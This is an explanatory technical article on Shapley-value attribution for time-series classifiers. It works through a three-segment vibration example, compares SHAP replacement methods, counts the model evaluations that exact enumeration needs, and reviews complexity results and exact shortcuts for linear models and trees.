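# Shapley-value attribution for long signals: why exact calculation fails and how grouping samples into patches cuts the cost

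## How Shapley values attribute a prediction to parts of a signal

Shapley-value attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among the parts of the input. Each part receives a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. The calculation comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a rule for sharing a group's joint gains among its members. For a signal, a series of measurements (samples) in a fixed order, the result is a map of the stretches that influenced the output. Producing the map requires running the model on many altered copies of the signal, and the number of combinations to test doubles with each added part. This growth is the main difficulty with long signals, so users group neighbouring samples into fewer parts.

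The models are mostly classifiers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)*, explain neural networks that diagnose machine faults from vibration recordings. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, use accelerometer recordings of hand gestures and measurements of the changing brightness of stars. A classifier gives each class a score, such as a probability of 0.9 that a bearing is faulty. Before stopping the machine, an engineer may want to know which part of the recording produced that score.

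### Players, coalitions and coalition values

A *player* is a part of the input that receives a single attribution, such as one sample, one frequency or a whole stretch of the recording. A *coalition* is a set of players that keep their actual values while all the others take substitute values. The substitutes are needed because most models accept only inputs of a fixed size and cannot run on a recording with a segment removed. They come from *background data*, a collection of other signals, often drawn from the training set. The *coalition value* $v(S)$ is the model's average output for a coalition $S$ over the background data.

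Suppose the bearing recording consists of three segments, A, B and C, and each is a player. To find the value of the coalition AB, the engineer copies segment C from a background signal into the recording, runs the model, does the same with every other background signal and averages the outputs. Three players form eight coalitions, counting the empty one. In this invented example their values are:

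| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The complete recording scores 0.9, and the background signals on their own average 0.1. An explanation has to share out the difference, 0.8.

A *marginal contribution* is the change in coalition value when one player joins a coalition. It depends on which players are already in the coalition. For example, segment A adds 0.2 when it joins the empty coalition (from 0.1 to 0.3) and 0.6 when it joins B (from 0.2 to 0.8). A marginal contribution can also be negative, if adding the segment lowers the model's output for the class.

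### Averaging over joining orders

Shapley's solution adds the players one at a time, in every possible order (six orders for three players), and averages each player's marginal contributions over those orders.

| Joining order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
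| C, B, A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.433** | **0.333** | **0.033** |

In the top row, adding A raises the coalition value from 0.1 to 0.3, adding B raises it to 0.8, and adding C raises it to 0.9. Each row sums to 0.8 because the value always starts at 0.1 and ends at 0.9, so the averages also sum to 0.8.

For $d$ players, with $N$ the set of all of them, the Shapley value of player $i$ in this joining-order form is

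$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\right]$$

where the sum runs over all $d!$ orders $\pi$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of players that join before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders put the same players ahead of $i$ and so repeat the same marginal contribution. Collecting the repeats gives the subset form, the one most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

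*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains the fraction by counting orderings. The members of $S$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways, player $i$ comes next, and the other $d-|S|-1$ players can follow in any order. For segment A, the weights are 1/3 for joining no other segment, 1/6 for joining B, 1/6 for joining C and 1/3 for joining both. The weighted sum is 0.2/3 + 0.6/6 + 0.2/6 + 0.7/3, which is again 0.433.

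Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Players join in random order, so a coalition's weight depends on its size. The related Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally. In the example, it gives 0.425, 0.325 and 0.025, which sum to 0.775 and leave 0.025 of the 0.8 unattributed.

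### The properties that single it out

Shapley proved that only one sharing rule has all of the following properties, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, set out for machine-learning uses:

- **Efficiency:** the attributions add up to the value of the full coalition minus the value of the empty one.
- **Symmetry:** two players that make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them receive the same attribution.
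- **Null player:** a player that never changes any coalition value receives zero.
- **Additivity:** if a system adds the scores of two models, the attributions for the combined score are the sums of the attributions for each model.

Segment C is almost a null player. It adds nothing to the empty coalition, to A alone or to B alone, but it adds 0.1 when A and B are both present, so its attribution is small rather than zero.

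Shapley's theorem assumes that an empty coalition has a value of zero, but here that value is the model's average output on background data, 0.1. Chen, Dong and colleagues therefore subtract this average from every coalition value. The subtraction doesn't change the Shapley values, because a constant cancels out of every marginal contribution.

How much the properties matter is debatable. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that efficiency is the property that matters for explaining models, because it ties the attributions to the quantity the user wants explained. But equal weighting is not the only way to satisfy efficiency, since the attributions add up to exactly 0.8 under any set of probabilities over the six joining orders. With a signal, a user might reasonably prefer chronological order and count only the top row of the table. The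 attributions would then be 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and B would outrank A. Equal weighting spares the user from defending a particular order, but a user who knows that later segments matter only as responses to earlier ones could have good reason to give it up.

### Interaction terms

The averages conceal why A is worth so much more in B's company. An *interaction term* isolates the part of the output that appears only when all members of a given set of players are present. Game theorists call it a Harsanyi dividend. Il Idrissi and colleagues build the terms from the smallest coalitions upwards, subtracting from each coalition value whatever its smaller subsets already account for:

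$$w(S) = v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}w(T)$$

The starting point is the empty coalition, whose term is its own value, 0.1. In the example the single segments come next:

- A: 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2
- B: 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1
- C: 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

Each pair then loses the starting 0.1 and the terms of its two members:

- AB: 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4
- AC: 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0 = 0
- BC: 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 − 0 = 0

The term for all three segments together is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1. Excluding the starting 0.1, the terms sum to 0.8, the same difference that the Shapley values add up to.

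*HarsanyiNet* (2023), which presents a neural network designed to make Shapley values quick to compute, describes each term as an AND relationship among its members. The 0.4 for AB fits this description because half of the total effect requires both segments. This might happen if the classifier responds to two impacts a certain distance apart. Terms can also be negative, typically when two segments carry the same evidence. Suppose a different model scores 0.1 on background data and 0.5 whenever it receives A, B or both. The terms for A and B are then 0.4 each, and the term for the pair is −0.4, which cancels the double counting.

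The Shapley value splits every interaction term equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{w(S)}{|S|}$$

| Interaction term | Size | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | – | – |
| B | 0.1 | – | 0.1 | – |
| AB | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| ABC | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| **Total** | **0.8** | **0.433** | **0.333** | **0.033** |

This table also contains the core of Shapley's proof, in the version that Sarpong and Commey give. Each interaction term can be treated as a small game in which a coalition earns the term if it includes all the term's members and earns nothing otherwise. Any other player is a null player and receives zero. The members are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal amounts, and efficiency makes those amounts add up to the term. Additivity then allows each player's amounts to be summed across the games. Every possible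 list of coalition values is a sum of such games, so only one rule can satisfy all four properties.

Splitting shared terms equally loses information. More than half of A's 0.433 comes from terms it shares with other segments, but readers cannot tell this from the value alone. A model without interactions, in which A added 0.433, B 0.333 and C 0.033, would have the same Shapley values.

### SHAP and the meaning of absence

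The discussion so far has assumed a complete list of coalition values. Shapley's theorem applies to any such list, however it was obtained. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a machine-learning model is not a cooperative game by default, so someone first has to decide what the absence of a part means.

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, combines the 1953 sharing rule with one such decision. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) considered explanations that consist of a base value plus one number for each part present. They showed that only Shapley values meet three requirements. The base value and the attributions must add up to the model's output (in the example, 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9). A missing part must receive an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a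 part's marginal contributions rise or stay the same for every coalition, its attribution must not fall. Sarpong and Commey trace the use of Shapley values on individual predictions to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Lundberg and Lee's name and software made the idea popular, and many people now call any Shapley-value explanation of a model "SHAP". These explanations can differ because there are three common ways to replace absent players.

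**Baseline replacement** takes all the substitute values from one fixed signal. Papadeas and colleagues compare a signal of zeros with the average of the training signals. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), a method for series with several channels, uses each channel's mean over a background set. The value of a coalition is then a single model output, and every attribution depends on the chosen signal. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each input has a Shapley value of 1/2, but with a baseline of (1, 0), the second input receives the whole 1 because the first never changes.

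**Interventional replacement**, the version used in the definition of coalition value above, averages over many background signals. The absent players take their values together from one background signal at a time, so an absent stretch keeps its natural shape, but any relation between the absent players and the ones that stay is lost. Baseline replacement is the special case with a single background signal.

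**Conditional replacement** takes substitute values only from signals that match the actual signal on the players present. If only segment A is present and it contains a strong impact, the values for B and C come from signals with the same impact in A. The coalition value is $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, the expected output of the model $f$ for a random signal $X$ that matches the actual signal $x$ on the coalition $S$.

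Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version and then approximated it by treating the parts of the input as independent, which gives the interventional version. The two versions agree exactly when the parts are independent. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that widely used SHAP algorithms typically compute interventional values. Neighbouring samples of a signal are rarely independent, so the two versions can give different values for it.

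*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example in which conditional and interventional replacement produce different attributions. A model receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. Suppose both inputs are 1. Under conditional replacement, knowing the second input reveals the first, so the empty coalition has value 0.5 and every other coalition has value 1. Each input receives 0.25, even though the model ignores the second. Under interventional replacement, fixing the second input leaves the average output at 0.5, so the first input receives 0.5 and the second receives zero.

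Janzing and colleagues conclude that the interventional version is the right definition, and that approximating the conditional version more accurately would make attributions worse. Their causal argument is that the explanation concerns what the model does with its inputs, and that setting one input by hand does not change the others, even if they are correlated in the real world. This argument is persuasive for an engineer who wants to know which segments drove a classifier's output. Conditional values are better suited to showing which segments carry information about the output, whether or not the model uses them.

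The conditional version also has a practical problem with measured signals. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers an input whose every value is unique in the training data, as is likely with continuous measurements. Fixing any one player then leaves only the input itself as a match, so the first player to join receives the entire difference. Averaging over orders gives all players equal attributions, so the three segments of the bearing recording would get 0.267 each. Counting near matches reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how close a match must be.

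Interventional replacement joins stretches of one recording to stretches of another, so the result may be unlike anything in the model's training data. An abrupt change in the signal where they join could itself alter the output, and the Shapley values would attribute that effect to the segments on either side. How severe this is depends on the background data and on where the joins fall.

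## Counting the model evaluations an exact calculation needs

A user can estimate the cost of an exact calculation before running it. The unit of cost is the *model evaluation*, one run of the model on one altered input. With $d$ players, $n$ background signals and $t$ seconds per evaluation, the running time is approximately

$$T \approx 2^d \times n \times t$$

Adding a single player doubles the time, as does doubling the number of background signals. Long signals have hundreds or thousands of potential players, so the factor $2^d$ outweighs the other two.

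### Why $d$ players need $2^d$ coalition values

A player is either in a coalition or out of it, so each new player doubles the number of possible coalitions, and $d$ players form $2^d$ coalitions. The three segments of the bearing recording form eight, 10 would form 1,024, and 20 would form 1,048,576. *Exact enumeration* calculates the Shapley values from the values of all $2^d$ coalitions.

It cannot leave any of them out. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, write each Shapley value as a weighted sum of coalition values instead of marginal contributions:

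$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|-1}}-\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{v(S)}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}$$

Coalitions that include player $i$ count positively and the rest count negatively. For the bearing recording the weights are:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition value | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight for A | −1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
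| Weight for B | −1/3 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Weight for C | −1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the values by A's weights and adding the results gives 0.433, as before. No weight is zero, so an error in any coalition value changes all three attributions. If nothing is known about the model, an untested coalition could have any value. Some kinds of model allow a faster exact calculation, but complexity proofs make a fast exact method for all models unlikely.

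The table also shows that the segments share the same eight coalition values and differ only in the weights, so explaining all the players takes no more model evaluations than explaining one. Recomputing the values for each player would take $d$ times as many. The program doesn't have to store the coalition values, because it can keep one running total per player and add each new value to every total with the appropriate weight.

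Averaging over joining orders needs no more coalition values than the subset form, because a coalition's value depends only on which players are present. All the orders that pass through a coalition can therefore share its value. With 20 players, there are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ joining orders. Each coalition of ten occurs in $10!\times10!$ of them, or about 13 trillion, but its value has to be computed only once.

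Some software uses more evaluations than necessary. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, has an exact method that goes through every joining order and evaluates the model after each player joins. This takes $d \times d!$ evaluations, and the documentation recommends the method only for fewer than about seven players. It also notes that $2^d$ evaluations would be enough. For ten players, that would reduce the count from about 36 million to 1,024, so a user should check which count applies before concluding that an exact calculation is too slow.

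### From coalitions to running time

Each coalition value is an average over the background data, so it takes one evaluation per background signal. The full coalition needs only one evaluation because it has no absent players to replace. The exact calculation therefore takes $(2^d-1)\,n+1$ evaluations. Chen and colleagues use five background signals per class, or 15 in total for their simulated machine with three classes. With that background, the three-segment example would need 106 evaluations.

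The time per evaluation depends on the model and the hardware, and the user can measure it by timing a few hundred altered signals. Rundel and colleagues suggest that one model run could plausibly take a tenth of a second. Chen and colleagues report that a sampling method took 61 seconds to explain one 2,000-sample signal. Their formula for the amount of computation implies about 50,000 evaluations for that run, or roughly 800 a second, including the time to convert each altered spectrum back into a signal. The table compares two cases: that speed with 15 background signals, and a very favourable one million evaluations a second with a single background signal.

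| Players | Coalitions | 1,000,000 evaluations a second, 1 background signal | 800 evaluations a second, 15 background signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 1 second | 5.5 hours |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 18 minutes | 233 days |
| 40 | 1.10 trillion | 13 days | 650 years |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years | 670,000 years |

Every ten additional players multiply the time by 1,024, and measured times follow this pattern. *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides a power network's carbon emissions among its generators and consumers, which requires solving an optimisation problem for each coalition. On a machine with two graphics processors and 16 processor cores, the exact calculation took 3,032 minutes (about two days) for 26 players. Five more players should multiply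 that by 32, to about 97,000 minutes, and the paper reports about 100,000 minutes (roughly ten weeks) for 31 players.

### The lengths of real signals

If every sample is a player, real recordings lie far beyond the end of the table. Since $2^d$ is about $10^{0.301d}$, multiplying the number of samples by 0.301 gives the approximate number of digits in the count. The vibration signals of Chen and colleagues have 2,000 samples and so about $10^{602}$ coalitions. The datasets that Papadeas and colleagues use range from 150 samples to several thousand:

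| Dataset | Measurement | Channels × samples | Coalitions, one channel | Coalitions, all channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Position during a drawing or pointing gesture | 1 × 150 | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴⁵ |
| MilitaryPress | Positions of joints during a strength exercise | 8 × 161 | 10⁴⁸ | 10³⁸⁸ |
| UWAVE | Acceleration of a hand | 3 × 315 | 10⁹⁵ | 10²⁸⁴ |
| EOG | Electrical signals around the eye | 2 × 1,250 | 10³⁷⁶ | 10⁷⁵³ |
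| Kepler light curves | Brightness of a star | 1 × 4,767 | 10¹⁴³⁵ | 10¹⁴³⁵ |

Even the shortest of these, GunPoint, would take more than $10^{31}$ years at one million evaluations a second.

A signal with $c$ channels of $L$ samples each has $cL$ players and therefore $2^{cL}$ coalitions, which is the single-channel count, $2^L$, raised to the power $c$. Even with only ten segments per channel, three channels form more than a billion coalitions, compared with 1,024 for one channel.

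The user can avoid the extra players in two ways, and each changes the explanation. One is to treat a stretch of time as a single player across all the channels. This keeps the count at $2^{10}$ for ten segments, but the result no longer distinguishes between channels. The other is to explain one channel at a time while the others keep their actual values, which requires only 3 × 1,024 coalition values. The attributions would then describe three separate comparisons and would not generally add up to the difference between the model's output for the complete recording and its average output on background data. For example, if two channels carry the same evidence, replacing either one alone may not change the output, and both would then receive attributions of zero.

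A transform can also increase the number of players, since a spectrogram often has more pixels than the original signal has samples.

### What faster hardware and a smaller background buy

Faster hardware reduces $t$ and a smaller background reduces $n$, but neither affects $2^d$. A calculation that runs $k$ times faster can include $\log_2 k$ more players in the same time:

| Speed-up | Additional players |
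|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 |
| 15 times | 3.9 |
| 100 times | 6.6 |
| 1,000 times | 10 |
| 1,000,000 times | 20 |

Each added player doubles the number of evaluations, so a thousandfold speed-up extends exact enumeration only from 20 players to 30. Even a trillionfold speed-up would add only about 40 players, far too few for a signal of 2,000 samples.

**Batching**, which Captum offers as a setting, passes several altered signals to the model in one call. This uses a graphics processor more efficiently and can speed up the calculation considerably, but the model still processes the same number of altered signals.

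Reducing the background data from 15 signals to one allows about four more players for the same number of model evaluations. Papadeas and colleagues chose a single background signal for this reason. In their preliminary tests, a set of random training signals gave slightly better explanations but required much more computation. Their result supports using a small background for those datasets, although every attribution then depends on the one signal chosen.

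**Choosing a coalition value that is faster to compute** has a similar effect. Interventional replacement takes less work than conditional replacement, but Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) point out in *groupShapley* that the exponential growth then "just kicks in a bit later".

**Reordering the coalitions** can avoid some evaluations. The exact method in the SHAP library orders them by a Gray code, so each coalition differs from the previous one by a single player. For the three segments, one such order is none, A, AB, B, BC, ABC, AC, C. If the player that changes has the same value in the actual and background signals, the input stays the same and the program can reuse the last output. This helps with tables of data in which many entries match the background. Measured signals rarely match a background signal exactly, except where both contain a run of zeros, so reordering will usually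 avoid few evaluations.

Feng and colleagues replaced the optimisation problem itself with a neural network that predicts each coalition's value. Their method ran between 10,000 and 100,000 times faster than sampling without the neural network. The same speedup would let exact enumeration handle only 13 to 17 more players in the same time. The largest network they studied has 1,951 players, so they still could not test every coalition and instead sampled 100 million.

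### Limits in practice

Most stated limits for exact enumeration lie between about 14 and 30 players. Sarpong and Commey consider it generally infeasible above 20. Jullum and colleagues put the limit at one or two dozen and observe that the arithmetic alone becomes intractable beyond that, even if the coalition values take little computation. SHAP's documentation recommends its exact method for fewer than about 15 players that differ from the background. Feng and colleagues, who could leave a single calculation running for weeks, put the limit at around 30.

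Exact enumeration is practical below these limits. SHAP's *Exact explainer* demonstration explains 100 predictions on a small table of income data in about 12 seconds.

The number of evaluations also grows with the number of predictions, because each new signal needs its own set of coalition values. Explaining 1,000 recordings instead of one increases the evaluations about as much as adding ten players. Researchers who test approximate methods need exact Shapley values for many predictions to measure the errors. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) restricted such tests to 14 players, or 16,384 evaluations per prediction, because of limited computing power. The benchmark in *shapiq* (2024), a software package for Shapley values and interactions, covers up to 16 players, and computing its coalition values took around 240 processor-hours.

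For a particular signal, the user can turn the cost formula around and start from the time available:

$$d_{\max} \approx \log_2\frac{T}{n\,t}$$

At 800 evaluations a second and with 15 background signals, an exact calculation can handle at most 17 players in an hour, 22 in a day and 30 in a year.

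## Checking whether the model allows a cheaper exact calculation

These limits assume that the program can only run the model and read its output, but some models have a structure that makes most of those runs unnecessary. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 takes 999,999 additions, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the total in three steps. A sum over $2^d$ coalitions may have a similar shortcut, so the number of coalitions does not by itself make the problem hard. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the type of model, the method for replacing absent players and the distribution of the data.

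### What "NP-hard" and "#P-hard" mean

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as $d^2$ or $d^3$. With $d = 2{,}000$ players, $d^3$ is eight billion steps, which a computer can manage, while $2^d$ is far too many.

Computer scientists show that a problem probably has no polynomial-time method by relating it to other problems for which no one has found one. An example is number partitioning, the problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The list 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 can, since 3 + 2 = 2 + 1 + 1 + 1. Checking a proposed split takes a few additions, but finding one can be very slow if the list is long and the numbers are large. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check in this way. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time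 method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as counting the equal splits of a list. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, because any count above zero means the answer is "yes". A problem is *#P-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would let us solve all of these counting problems in polynomial time.

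Both labels describe the worst case for a class of models, so a particular neural network may allow a quick exact calculation even though neural networks in general do not.

### Why the average output decides the difficulty

In the simplest case, the players vary independently, so conditional and interventional replacement give the same result. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) proved that calculating Shapley values in this case is as hard as calculating the model's average output, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

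Half of the proof follows from the efficiency property. Subtracting all the Shapley values from the model's output for the actual signal leaves the model's average output, so calculating the Shapley values must be at least as hard as calculating the average.

The other half shows how to get Shapley values from averages. A coalition's weight depends only on its size, so the calculation needs only the total of the coalition values at each size, with and without the player in question. For segment A of the bearing recording, the totals are:

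| Other segments present | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total with A | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Weight | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The weighted differences are 0.2/3 + 0.8/6 + 0.7/3, which gives the familiar 0.433. To find the totals without visiting every coalition, suppose that B and C each join with probability $q$ and otherwise take random background values. With A absent, the average output is

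$$0.1(1-q)^2+0.3\,q(1-q)+0.2\,q^2$$

Calculating this average for three different values of $q$ gives three equations, which we can solve for the three totals. In general, we need to calculate about $2d$ averages for each player and then solve a system of linear equations.

According to Van den Broeck and colleagues, the average output is easy to calculate for linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, calculates a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through an S-shaped curve to produce a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that its average output is #P-hard to calculate, even if every combination of input values is equally likely.

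The proof uses number partitioning, and the connection is easiest to see when the weights are large. The S-shaped curve is then almost a step, so the average output is close to the share of combinations whose weighted sum exceeds a threshold. If the weights are proportional to the numbers on a list, moving the threshold from just below half their total to just above it changes the average output by the share of combinations that sum to exactly half, and each of those combinations is an equal split of the list. Neural networks with the same S-shaped units include logistic regression as a special case, so exact calculation is at least as hard for them.

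For logistic regression, we can explain the log-odds instead of the probability. The log-odds are a weighted sum of the inputs, so their Shapley values take almost no computation, but the attributions are then in log-odds and do not add up to a difference in probability. This doesn't help with a deep network, whose log-odds are not a linear function of the signal.

Shapley values with conditional replacement become much harder to compute when the players depend on one another. Van den Broeck and colleagues considered a model that returns one of its inputs, with data in which all the other inputs depend on that one. Even for this model, deciding whether a Shapley value exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard. When the distribution is a finite dataset, computing the average output takes only one pass through the data, but computing conditional Shapley values is still #P-hard. A simple model therefore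 does not guarantee that conditional values can be computed efficiently.

### Which models have a fast exact method

Marzouk and colleagues extended the analysis to baseline and interventional replacement. In the table, "fast" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means one almost certainly does not.

| Model | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional, independent players | Conditional, dependent players |
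|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Decision tree | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that adds or averages outputs | Fast | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Tree ensemble that votes for a class | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The fast interventional results apply to data from a hidden Markov model, which generates a series from an unseen state that changes from step to step. A machine that switches between normal and faulty running could produce such a series. The method writes the model being explained as a chain of matrices, one for each position in the input. Multiplying the matrices in order computes the sum over all coalitions and all background series one position at a time, so computation time grows polynomially with the length of the series. The proofs assume that each input takes a limited set of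 values, as the samples of a digitised recording do.

An ensemble that votes is harder to explain than one that averages because the vote depends on all the trees at once. Marzouk and colleagues prove this using a logical formula made of $m$ clauses, each a condition on a few on/off variables. Each variable is a player that is on in the actual input and off in the baseline, so each coalition is one setting of the variables. Another player is a master switch. For each clause, one tree votes "yes" if the clause holds and the master switch is on. Another $m-1$ trees always vote "no", so "yes" wins only if all $m$ clauses hold. The master switch therefore has a positive Shapley value exactly when some setting satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such a setting exists is NP-hard. If the ensemble averaged its outputs instead, a program could explain each tree separately and add the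 results, because Shapley values are additive. Users of a voting ensemble may therefore prefer to explain the average score of its trees.

The proof for neural networks also uses a vote. Members have different numbers of votes, and a motion passes once the votes in favour reach a quota. A network can compute the outcome of such a vote. Even deciding whether a given member ever changes the outcome is hard, and this is equivalent to deciding whether a player's Shapley value is zero. The proof needs only baseline replacement, so exact calculation remains hard even when the background data is reduced to a single signal.

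### Linear models

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight $w_j$ and adds a constant $b$. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, set out why its Shapley values need no enumeration, following an argument by Lundberg and Lee:

1. In a coalition $S$, each present player contributes its weight times its actual value $x_j$. Each absent player contributes, on average, its weight times its mean value in the background data, $\bar z_j$. The coalition value is therefore
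$$v(S)=b+\sum_{j\in S}w_jx_j+\sum_{j\notin S}w_j\bar z_j$$
2. When player $i$ joins, only its own term changes, from $w_i\bar z_i$ to $w_ix_i$.
3. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so the average over all joining orders is that same number:
$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar z_i)$$

A sample with a weight of 2, an actual value of 0.5 and a background mean of 0.1 receives an attribution of 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8. Explaining a signal of 2,000 samples takes 2,000 subtractions and 2,000 multiplications, plus the calculation of the background means, and requires no model evaluations.

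### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of tests to its input and ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Each input reaches only one leaf, so the tree's output is a sum over leaves in which every other leaf contributes zero. Because Shapley values are additive, a program can compute them for each leaf separately and add the results.

Suppose a tree first tests whether the vibration in segment A is strong. If it is weak, the tree returns 0.1. If it is strong, the tree tests segment B and returns 0.3 if the vibration there is weak and 0.9 if it is strong. The vibration is strong in both segments of the recording and weak in both segments of the single background signal.

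| Leaf | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| A strong, B weak | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Both strong | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| **Total** | | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The first leaf applies only until A joins, so A always removes its 0.1. The second leaf applies only while A is present and B is absent. If A joins first, A adds 0.3 and B then removes it. If B joins first, the input never reaches this leaf. Averaged over the two orders, this leaf contributes 0.15 to A and −0.15 to B. At the third leaf, whichever segment joins second adds 0.9, so each averages 0.45. The totals are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. They sum to 0.8, the difference between the model's output with both segments present (0.9) and with neither (0.1).

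For a larger tree, suppose that reaching a leaf of value $u$ requires $p$ players to be present and $q$ others to be absent. Counting joining orders gives each player that must be present

$$u\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}$$

and each player that must be absent

$$-u\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!}$$

Players that don't affect the path to a leaf get zero attribution from that leaf. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and background signals. A tree with 50 leaves requires 50 leaf calculations per background signal, regardless of how many samples the recording contains.

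TreeSHAP, the SHAP library's method for trees, calculates interventional values in polynomial time. It was originally described as a method for conditional values, but Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that no corrected version could calculate those exactly in polynomial time unless every #P problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

The shortcut applies only to the inputs that the linear model or tree receives. If a program first reduces a vibration recording to its energy in ten frequency bands and passes those ten numbers to a tree, the shortcut attributes the tree's output to the bands. It cannot show which stretch of the recording mattered, because the full calculation from samples to output is not a single tree.

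### A sparse expansion of the model

Neural networks have no general shortcut, but some may behave almost as if they contained only a few interactions. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, writes a model $h$ as a sum of simple functions:

$$h(x)=\sum_k \hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x)$$

Each function $\Psi_k$ involves certain players, and the coefficient $\hat h(k)$ measures how much of it the model contains. The functions average to zero over the background distribution of any player they involve. When one of those players is absent, the whole term therefore drops out of the coalition value. The terms that involve exactly A and B add up to the interaction term for A and B, and the Shapley value again splits each term equally:

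$$\phi_i=\sum_{k\text{ involving }i}\frac{\hat h(k)\,\Psi_k(x)}{m_k}$$

Here $m_k$ is the number of players in term $k$. The formula is exact for independent players with a limited number of possible values. A complete expansion has at least $2^d$ terms, so the formula saves work only if most coefficients are zero or small enough to drop. For 20 players with two possible values each, the constant, single-player and pair terms total 211, compared with 1,048,576 terms in the complete expansion.

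Morales's expansion describes how the model's output depends on its players, unlike the signal's Fourier transform, which describes the recording as a sum of oscillations. A recording with three clear spectral peaks has a simple transform, but the network that classifies it may still combine hundreds of players. A classifier that responds only to a rapid vibration within segment A has an expansion with terms only for A, however complicated the waveform.

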